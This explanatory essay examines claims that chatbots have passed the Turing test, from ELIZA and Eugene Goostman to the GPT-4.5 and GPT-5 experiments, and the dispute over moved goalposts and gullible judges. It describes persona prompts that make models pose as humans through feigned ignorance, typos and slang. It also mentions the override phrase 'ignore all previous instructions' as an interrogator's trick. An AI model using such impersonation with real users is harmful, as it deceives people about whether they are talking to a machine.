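# Moved Goalposts or Gullible Judges? The Dispute over Chatbots That Pass the Turing Test

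## What are the two accusations, and where did they come from?

In the Turing test, a human interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot do so reliably. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. It returned to the news in April 2025, after Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a three-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and must say which is the human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the test is one "of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". Elsewhere online, people who accepted the result accused the doubters of demanding impossibly sharp interrogators in order to deny it.

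Both replies are accusations against the other side. The goalpost charge is that critics change the standard for machine intelligence after a machine has met it. The gullibility charge is that people impressed by chatbots mistake fluency for intelligence or for a mind. Both charges are decades older than large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4.5, which developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text. People on both sides still argue over what Turing wrote.

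### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) sits in another and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then says which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their replies so that their voices don't reveal who they are. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for asking whether machines can think. Later in the paper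 he described a version with a computer as A and a man as B, which is closer to how people have understood the test since. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, listed the participants in his introduction as a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil".

Deception is therefore part of the design. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would, and his specimen dialogue fits this. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness (the player under questioning) answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a slow and slightly wrong answer is what one would expect from a person, and he remarked that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. He also thought that the interrogator could ask about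 almost any field of human endeavour. In the dialogue, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a move in a chess endgame.

Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and would therefore lose the game. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. On his account, then, a pass is good evidence that a machine thinks, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

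The numbers come from a forecast later in the paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time. Turing's forecast allowed the interrogator to be right 70% of the time, so the machine could lose most of its games. Turing was estimating how far the engineering would get by about 2000, and he did not write that such a machine would have passed. His standard was that the machine should fool the interrogator as often as the man does, and nobody can turn that into a percentage without first finding out how often men succeed in the original game.

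Turing's description of the game sets no pass mark or time limit. Later organisers took both from his forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. They subtracted 70 from 100 and treated 30% as the share of judges a machine had to fool, and it became customary to stop after five minutes.

Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

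### ELIZA and the gullibility charge

Sixteen years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program called ELIZA, which held simple conversations in typed English. In its best-known form it followed a script named DOCTOR and imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, a kind of therapist who mostly restates what the patient says.

ELIZA searched the user's line for keywords from a stored list. Each keyword had a set of patterns, and each pattern had templates for a reply. If a pattern fitted, the program cut the sentence into pieces, swapped the pronouns ("my" became "your", "me" became "you") and put the pieces into a template. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". When a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA returned "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Nothing in the program represented a boyfriend or what it means to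 make someone go somewhere. ELIZA's role as a therapist hid this, because a therapist can ask about any subject without appearing to know about it.

Weizenbaum had not designed the program to stir people's feelings, and he was disturbed when users began to credit it with understanding and motives. A decade later he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He thought users unconsciously took the program's questions as a sign of interest in them, even when they knew it felt nothing. Alan Kay, a computer pioneer who knew Weizenbaum, recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* that he was shocked. In the same article, the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican said that deceiving people had turned out to be much easier than anyone thought, which somewhat undermines Turing's test because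 it depends on deception.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle popularised the name "ELIZA effect" for this tendency. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described it as people's readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that a computer has put together. He gave the trivial example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction, which might lead a naive customer to think the machine is grateful.

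ELIZA's users may not have been as fooled as the usual story suggests. Turkle observed that some tried to expose the program, but many more avoided questions they knew would make it talk nonsense, because they wanted to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, thinks that long sessions mostly turn into play. Weizenbaum often told a story about his secretary being taken in by ELIZA. In a 2019 interview, his daughter Miriam said she had always heard arrogance in the story, because he saw a foolish woman and missed that she needed somewhere to put her feelings. The term "ELIZA effect" covers both users who are fooled and users who play along, even though they are not making the same mistake.

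In a Turing test the difference should matter less, because the interrogator's job is to find the machine. But Jones and Bergen note in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) that a system might still do well either because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators are very credulous. To address this, they included ELIZA as one of the witnesses. If interrogators can identify ELIZA but not the newer system, credulity alone does not explain the newer system's success.

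### The AI effect and the goalpost charge

Turing had expected people to start describing machines as thinking, but those who followed the field tended to notice usage shifting the other way. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which people stop regarding a solution as evidence of intelligence once researchers have found it. Other fields absorb the solution, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This is now known as the AI effect.

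The most familiar version of this idea is the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as Tesler's Theorem. He used it to make the point that soon after somebody programs a mental function, people stop considering it an essential part of real thought. Hofstadter helped to spread the classic statements of both the AI effect and the ELIZA effect, and he evidently saw no contradiction in holding that people give machines too little credit in one way and too much in another.

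Much of the evidence for the AI effect concerns what people call "AI". Optical character recognition (software that reads printed text) and speech recognition were once core problems of AI, but people began to call them ordinary engineering when they became reliable. To support the goalpost charge, the evidence would have to show something like a broken promise to call a machine intelligent if it could read print, and this change of label does not show that.

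Chess is a closer example of moved goalposts. People had long treated skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, and Turing included a chess problem among his sample questions. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Critics then argued that the machine had used brute force, searching enormous numbers of positions, and had understood nothing. A few years later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the general pattern, saying that once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation".

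This has two possible explanations. One is that people want to keep a special place for human beings, so they find a reason to discount whatever a machine has just done. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested a motive of this sort. The other is that they learned something about chess. Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had reasoned as Hofstadter did was correcting a mistake when they gave up the belief that great chess requires general intelligence.

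But a critic can say after every defeat that the task turned out not to need intelligence. Readers cannot tell whether this is an honest correction or a convenient excuse without knowing what that particular critic said about chess before 1997. General observations like McCorduck's and Tesler's do not help, because they do not name anyone.

### Eugene Goostman, 2014

The two accusations first clashed in public over an actual Turing test in June 2014. The University of Reading held a competition at the Royal Society in London, where 30 judges typed to people and programs for five minutes at a time. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported that a program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of them and beat four other programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's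 *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014). The next day, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the test "for the very first time" and had reached a milestone set by Turing.

Turing had not set the 30% mark. It took his forecast of how often judges would identify the machine correctly and restated it as how often they would be fooled. A press report from that month, which survives as RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), says the program fooled 10 of 30 judges. The milestone required more than 30%, so with one fewer judge the program would have missed it. The sample was also so small that a standard 95% interval around the result runs from roughly 19% to 51%.

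Most of the criticism was about the character the program's makers gave it, a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, who led the team, explained the choice to The Independent in *Turing Test breakthrough as super-computer becomes first to convince us it's human*. He said such a boy can claim to know anything, while his age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Judges could also put odd English down to his being foreign. The philosopher Markus Pantsar, in Elaph's Arabic-language article *معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026), said that for this reason the program was not playing the game fairly.

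Goostman's role as a boy, like ELIZA's as a therapist, lowered what the other person expected, so that evasions passed for personality. When Marcus asked the program whether it read The New Yorker, it replied, "I read a lot of books … So many—I don't even remember which ones." A 2012 analysis had already listed its standard moves, which were to change the subject, ask a question back, or make a joke. In the report that RUSSOFT reposted, Veselov himself says that the program simply imitates a human and was no leap forward for AI.

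People who accused the critics of moving the goalposts could point out that the program had beaten the organisers' mark, only for critics to say that the mark did not count. The evidence for the gullibility charge was that a third of the judges had fallen for tricks. The gullibility charge fits the facts of 2014 much better, because the organisers had taken the mark from Turing's forecast and there is little sign that the critics had ever accepted it. The objection to the persona is weaker than it looks, though. Turing's game has a man pretending to be a woman, and nothing in his rules forbids a machine to pretend to be a boy. If the persona makes the test too easy, that is a fault in the test as much as in the program.

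### Competence, mind and danger

In the 2014 reports, people were already using the same result to answer different questions. The Christian Science Monitor granted that the program might have met Turing's definition of a thinking machine, then asked whether it could really think. Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, told The Independent that the program's success was likely to prompt concerns about the future of computing. Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that the success did not herald SkyNet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. The reports raise at least three questions, which people arguing about moved goalposts and gullible judges regularly conflate.

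One question is about competence: what the system can do, under which conditions, and how reliably. Experiments can answer it. A Turing test directly measures one competence, the ability to pass for a person in a typed conversation of a certain length with a certain kind of interrogator. Whether it measures anything broader requires further argument.

Whether the system has a mind, meaning that it understands what it writes or has experiences, is a separate question from whether it is competent. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known case for separating the two in 1980. In his Chinese room, which Elaph retells, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with Chinese symbols and English instructions for using them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back suitable answers, and they conclude that he knows the language, though he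 understands none of it. If Searle is right, no number of good answers can establish understanding. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. Turing, who thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, would not have wanted to delay the test until they settled it.

A machine's danger does not follow simply from its competence or from whether it has a mind. Deep Blue was supremely good at chess and threatened nobody. ELIZA had almost no competence, and hardly anyone who knew how it worked thought it had a mind, but Weizenbaum came to regard it as a warning. He called computerised psychotherapy an obscene idea, and he argued against letting computers spread unchecked through daily life because his own program had so easily led people to believe it was more than it was. For him, the charge of gullibility was also a claim about risk, because people's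 beliefs about a machine could cause harm whether or not they were true.

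## What did the tests of 2023 to 2026 find?

For decades most Turing tests were competitions, including the one where Eugene Goostman succeeded in 2014. The best known, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1990 to 2020 and never awarded its grand prize. Few of these events were controlled experiments. Once chatbots built on LLMs were good enough that they might pass, Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), began a series of tests that included a deliberately weak program for comparison.

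In one-to-one chats in 2023, GPT-4 passed for human about half the time at best. Two years later, interrogators compared GPT-4.5 directly with a person and picked GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three games out of four. Both models were playing a character that the experimenters had written, and GPT-4.5 usually lost without one.

### Public games in 2023

In 2023 the AI company AI21 Labs ran a web game called Human or Not. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, with 20 seconds for each turn, and then guessed which it was. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), players recognised people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time. The bots therefore passed for people in about 40% of their chats. Jones and Bergen thought this figure was hard to interpret. Two minutes left little time for difficult questions, and players spent some of it trying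 to prove they were human, because the game did not separate interrogators from witnesses. The game also had no weak program for comparison, so nobody could tell whether a good bot had fooled the players or they weren't paying attention.

Their own version was a two-party test, in which interrogators had five minutes with a single partner. They recruited players through social media and analysed 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and 45 setups of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which varied the model, its settings and its prompt (the written instructions it receives before the conversation). The software delayed each machine's replies to imitate human typing speed.

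GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 6% with the worst one, over only 18 games, to 49.7% with the best, over 855. With a prompt that AI21 had published, it scored 21%, though over only 43 games. Human witnesses scored 66%. ELIZA scored 22%, higher than every GPT-3.5 witness, the best of which scored 20%. This may be partly because ELIZA lacks the wordy helpfulness that people had come to expect from AI.

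The winning prompt, code-named Dragon, is a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a particular kind of person. Dragon's persona is young and a bit sassy, types mostly in lower case, misspells words in haste, swears occasionally, doesn't know much and is bad at maths. Goostman's schoolboy was also ignorant and wrote clumsily. Dragon also tells the model not to try very hard to convince anybody. Models generally scored higher when their prompts asked for more spelling mistakes.

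Jones and Bergen list several weaknesses of the study. Volunteers from social media are not a cross-section of the public. Some human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun, which lowered the human score. The software also gave more games to the prompts that were doing well, so the low scores are based on few games. Dragon was the best of dozens of witnesses, so some of its lead may have been luck.

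The researchers called the result ambiguous because GPT-4's pass rate with the Dragon prompt was not statistically different from 50% but was well below that of the human witnesses. They planned to register the systems and pass criteria before testing again in a more controlled setting.

### Why a pass is a null result

An interrogator who cannot tell people from machines will be right half the time, so the usual pass mark is 50%. It is hard to prove that a machine has met this mark, because an ordinary statistical test checks whether the gap between a score and 50% is too large for chance to explain easily. To say that a machine has passed, a researcher has to claim that there is no gap, which statisticians call confirming the null hypothesis.

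Failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists, because a researcher can miss a real one by running too few games or by recruiting interrogators who don't care. With only 30 judges, Goostman's score of one in three was hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Interrogators who guess at random will give any witness about 50%, whatever it types.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to deal with this problem. Interrogators who were guessing would take ELIZA for a human half the time too. If they reliably spot ELIZA, they must be paying some attention, and the experiment must have enough games to detect at least a large difference. Before their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen registered the rule that GPT-4 would pass if ELIZA scored significantly below 50% and GPT-4 did not.

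That study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, was another two-party test with five-minute games. The 500 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played once, and about 100 interrogators questioned each kind of witness. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. ELIZA's score was far enough below 50% to show that people weren't just guessing, so GPT-4 passed under the registered rule.

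Interrogators judged human witnesses to be human 67% of the time, however, significantly more often than they did GPT-4. If they met people and GPT-4 equally often, they would be right about 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses, or 56.5% overall, a little better than guessing. The study's title therefore slightly overstates the result, although interrogators' verdicts on GPT-4 alone were no better than chance.

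Scores in one of these tests do not reliably predict scores in another. In 2023 GPT-3.5 scored 14% with the Dragon prompt, over 28 games. In 2024 it reached 50% with an adapted version of the same prompt, but the experimenters had also switched to a newer release of the model and to paid participants. They had predicted that GPT-4 would do better than GPT-3.5, but found no significant difference.

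### Adding a person for comparison

In a two-party test, interrogators who tend to call everyone human will pass machines as well as people, and suspicious interrogators will fail both. A three-party test removes this bias because interrogators know that exactly one of their two partners is a person.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give this as one reason for changing the format. Another is that interrogators can compare the machine with a real person instead of with their own idea of one. They also think the three-party result means more. A machine that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a person, but they consider one that wins half of its three-party games indistinguishable from a person.

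Older models had done badly in this format. Jones and Bergen cite two experiments in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) found an even wider gap between machine and human in a live test, and they also tried an easier format.

Their project covers three language tasks and three vision tasks. The version in *Nature Human Behaviour* (October 2026) reports 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges. In an earlier version, with 25,650 tests, judges read finished conversations and decided whether a speaker was human. They recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The researchers average these two figures into a measure that they call imitation detectability:

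detectability = ½ × (share of humans judged human + share of machines judged machine)

The score is 0.5 if judges can only guess and 1 if they are always right. For conversation it was 0.57, almost exactly what the same formula gives for GPT-4 in the 2024 test. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed for human in 67% of verdicts when it was talking to other machines, compared with 64% for people talking to each other.

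The researchers then ran live three-party conversations through a mobile app, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges identified the machine every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that live judges did better because they could choose questions that targeted weak points, whereas people reading a transcript about films or sport couldn't ask anything. The live judges could ask about personal matters such as age and family. GPT-3.5-Turbo typically struggled to express human values and emotions, even though the researchers had given it a personal profile. The researchers also found that simple machine-learning programs identified machine answers much better than human judges did, so text that people can't tell apart may still contain differences that software can find.

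### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen ran their three-party test first with 126 psychology students at UCSD and then with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator questioned two witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama played with and without a persona. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

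| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the person significantly more than 50% of the time. This largely avoids the problem of the null result, because there is no need to prove that the machine and the person did equally well. In 2023 Jones and Bergen had called beating chance or the human baseline a more conservative standard, and no model had met it then.

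Llama's pass is less secure. It won significantly more than 50% of its games with the Prolific workers but only 45% with the students, which counts as a pass only because 45% was not significantly below 50%.

GPT-4.5 without a persona shows how lenient this criterion can be. With the workers it won 42% of 76 games, which is also not significantly below 50%, so it technically passed. If it had won the same share of about 110 games, it would have failed. Including ELIZA doesn't prevent this problem, because an experiment can be large enough to show that a program winning 27% of its games fails, but too small to show the same for one winning 42%. In the student group, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 28% of its games and clearly failed.

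The machines did worse with the students in every row of the table. The students shared a campus with the human witnesses, so they could ask about local knowledge, such as where people go for lunch. They also asked more questions about logic and maths than the workers did. But the students were more accurate with all but one type of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference.

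The 73% win rate also raises an objection. If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they should have split about evenly, yet reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so one person might well beat another. On their account, interrogators compare each witness with their own expectations of people and of AI, and a machine can fit those expectations better than a real person. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

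### What the persona prompt contributed

The 2025 persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after a pilot study with five prompts and seven models, then tested it in new games. The 73% comes from the new games, which matters because the best result from a pilot is likely to be partly luck.

The prompt without a persona told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also supplied the rules, recent news and things a real participant would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses currently on offer at UCSD. Yet without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. UC San Diego's press release, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, lists the sharp drop in performance without the persona among its key points.

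The people who wrote the prompt arguably deserve the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that all AI systems need some kind of instructions, and that ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. A model without any prompt would fail trivially, for instance by admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the prompted one without a prompt.

These are good reasons to count the pass. But Jones and Bergen accept that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen says in Dolan's article that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

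The human witnesses received no such instructions. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

The same caution applies to GPT-4o's low score of 21%, because it played only without a persona. Jones and Bergen cite a two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. The formats differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the 21% probably reflects GPT-4o's instructions more than its ability.

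### Fifteen minutes and GPT-5

The 2025 preprint covered only five-minute games. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026 adds an experiment with a 15-minute limit, to meet the objection that five minutes is too short. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, and nobody could end a game early. They exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona to GPT-5.

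GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both LLMs passed under the same rule as before. GPT-5's lead over 50% was borderline statistically significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests.

The margins were smaller than in the five-minute games on Prolific, where GPT-4.5 won 76% and Llama 65%. GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5, so its lower score may have nothing to do with time. Llama was the same model in both, and its drop of nine points is small enough to be chance. But interrogators in the five-minute experiments were more accurate against Llama in longer games, which is another hint that time helps them. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more.

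### Objections to the interrogators

Some people accepted the numbers but would not call the result a pass. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* wanted to wait until a machine had passed under much stricter conditions. The commenter had tried the public version of the game and asked both witnesses how many words there were in a nine-word question. The machine said eight and repeated its answer when challenged. The human said nine and seemed confused at being asked again.

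Another commenter replied that the result had met the terms of Turing's forecast. The sceptic then conceded that AI had probably passed the test as Turing described it, but still thought a stricter version would be a better sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad competence at about human level.

One game is not much evidence, and the commenter admitted that the opponent might have been one of the weaker models. But the experiment gives some support to the idea that better questions would expose the machine. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did this, and in 61% of games they made small talk. Jones and Bergen caution that these tactics may not have caused the better results, because the people who used them may simply have been better interrogators.

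They defend their choice of ordinary interrogators by saying that this is the most widely accepted form of the test and that Turing gave no details about who should take part. In 2023, interrogators who said they knew more about LLMs were more accurate, but this effect was absent in the 2024 test and inconsistent in the later ones. Frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference either.

None of these was a test with experts. The 2025 participants did not find out after each round whether they had been right, and Jones and Bergen say that practice with feedback, rewards for accuracy or specialist interrogators might change the outcome. The results are strong evidence about ordinary people in short conversations, even when they know that one of their two partners is a machine, but not about determined specialists.

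### One score against three bars

People have judged these results against three pass marks. Later organisers took the 30% mark from Turing's forecast. The 50% mark is based on whether interrogators do better than chance. Parity requires the machine to pass for human as often as people do.

In a three-party game, a machine reaches parity with the person when interrogators choose it 50% of the time, since they must pick one of the two as the human. In a two-party game, parity requires a rate of about two-thirds, because that is how often interrogators recognise people as human. The 2014 competition also put a person and a program side by side, so Goostman's test counts as three-party here.

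| Machine | Score | Format | 30% | 50% | Parity with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 33% | Three-party | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | Two-party | Fails | Fails | Fails (people scored 67%) |
| ELIZA, 2025 | 23% | Three-party | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-4 with persona, 2024 | 54% | Two-party | Passes | Passes | Fails (people scored 67%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, 2025 | 36% | Three-party | Passes | Fails | Fails |
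| GPT-4.5 with persona, 2025 | 73% | Three-party | Passes | Passes | Passes |

People who agree that GPT-4 scored 54% in 2024 can still disagree about whether it passed, because some set the bar at 50% and others expect parity with humans. GPT-4.5 without a persona gets the same three verdicts as Goostman. ELIZA fails on every bar, which is evidence against another Forum commenter's claim that it would have passed Turing's version in 1966.

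Jones and Bergen changed their standard between studies. In 2023 they discussed all three standards and called parity more stringent, but possibly unfair to machines, which have to deceive while people need only be honest. For 2024 they adopted 50%, with ELIZA as the check. GPT-4 met that standard and would have failed parity. They had registered the rule before they collected the data, which weakens any criticism a skeptic could make that the choice was convenient.

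After GPT-4 passed the two-party test, the researchers moved to a harder three-party format, in which a machine can reach 50% only if interrogators pick it as the human at least as often as they pick the real person. They again registered their hypotheses before the games, including the prediction that interrogators would be unable to tell the models with personas from people.

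## Did critics change their standard after the machines met it?

Starting in 2024, Jones and Bergen registered their standard in advance. Critics of AI rarely do anything so formal, so checking whether they moved the goalposts requires looking up what each critic said years ago.

People who accuse critics of moving the goalposts usually don't check whether those critics changed their standard. For the Turing test, the record of the best-known critics doesn't support the accusation. Gary Marcus dismissed the test in both 2014 and 2025, while Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind in the machines' favour.

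### The argument in Nature

The most ambitious recent attack on the sceptics appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Ben Bergen who ran the Turing tests).

They look for both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). According to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they say a system with general intelligence need not be perfect or master every subject, because no person does. It also need not work like a human brain or surpass people. They compare it with an individual person, not with the best performer in every field.

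They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it performs at gold-medal standard in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that the leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few people reach it and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

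In 2014 the organisers of the Reading competition treated passing the Turing test as a historic milestone. Chen and colleagues treat it as the lowest level of evidence, so their case doesn't depend on GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. A program might get through five minutes of chat by dodging questions, as Eugene Goostman did, but it can't solve a PhD-level problem that way.

Chen and colleagues argue from performance to intelligence by appealing to the way people judge one another. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they point out that people infer understanding in others from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever available hypothesis would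 best account for everything observed. Chen and colleagues think that people already credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than there is for LLMs, and that fairness requires the same treatment for machines.

Sceptics offer the rival explanation that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. This prediction can be tested, but when a model solves a new problem, a sceptic can reply that the problem wasn't new enough and predict failure on the next one. Chen and colleagues regard scaling back the hypothesis after each success in this way as dogmatic scepticism.

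This is a better version of the goalpost charge than the sayings of McCorduck and Tesler. It concerns a specific claim about how LLMs work and could apply to a critic who never cared about the Turing test. It also explains that moving a goalpost is wrong because the critic's claim no longer rules anything out.

Critics who change their standard aren't necessarily being dishonest. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that LLMs can interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. He gave original proofs and "Eleanor Rigby" as examples of work that needs extrapolation. Another replied that this distinction is hard to apply. The training text includes much of the internet, so it is very difficult to say what lies outside it, and by some mathematical definitions almost everything a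 network does with a new input is extrapolation. If nobody can say where interpolation ends, a sceptic can sincerely count each new success as interpolation.

Sometimes the sceptic is right to retreat. A mathematics paper quoted in the same discussion reports that people had announced AI solutions to four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, then found that the solutions were already in the literature. Doubting that those results were new was not dogmatic. Whether a retreat is dogmatic depends on whether the sceptic can give a reason like this each time.

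### Are humans and LLMs two comparable black boxes?

Several critics rejected the comparison with people. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat humans and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their output. He calls this symmetry "fictitious". Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, and they have no explanation of that behaviour that leaves out intelligence. Engineers designed LLMs, however, and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do, without supposing that they understand anything.

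Vannacci is right that people know more about how LLMs came to exist than about how minds did. But a model's training objective explains very little about how it solves a particular problem. He himself grants that the internal complexity makes the steps hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful". In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport raises a further difficulty. He compares the claim that LLM output is nothing but statistical prediction to the claim that human thought is nothing but neurons firing. Even if both are true, neither makes it pointless to study the resulting behaviour.

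Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. To establish that a system has it, he would need evidence that the system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour. But everything a computer does results from its mechanism, so however well a machine performed, it could meet this condition only if its builders had misunderstood it. If neuroscience fully explained human behaviour, the same reasoning would give people grounds to stop calling each other intelligent.

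The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the objection in a comment at Daily Nous. He began with an imaginary look-up table that contains a suitable reply to anything a person might type. A machine that used the table would give the right output with no intelligence except that of the people who compiled it. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is that if an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour even in principle, then intelligence cannot simply be the behaviour.

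Maudlin accepts that people infer intelligence in others from how they act. He adds that they also know they are dealing with a human being who has a normal brain and isn't cheating with a phone, and he sees no bias in using this relevant evidence. He compares judging intelligence to shopping for fruit. A glance is enough in an ordinary grocery, but a shopper who knows that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitation fruit should look more closely. The same caution seems reasonable with LLMs, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing to produce more writing like it.

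This shows that Chen and colleagues cannot settle the matter by pointing out that people would accept the same answers from a human, but it doesn't follow that LLMs lack intelligence. Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no. He did not move the goalposts, because he never set a goal that performance alone could reach. The fair complaint against him is that no test result would change his mind, although he says what else would count. A silicon-based alien would persuade him more readily, for example, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did.

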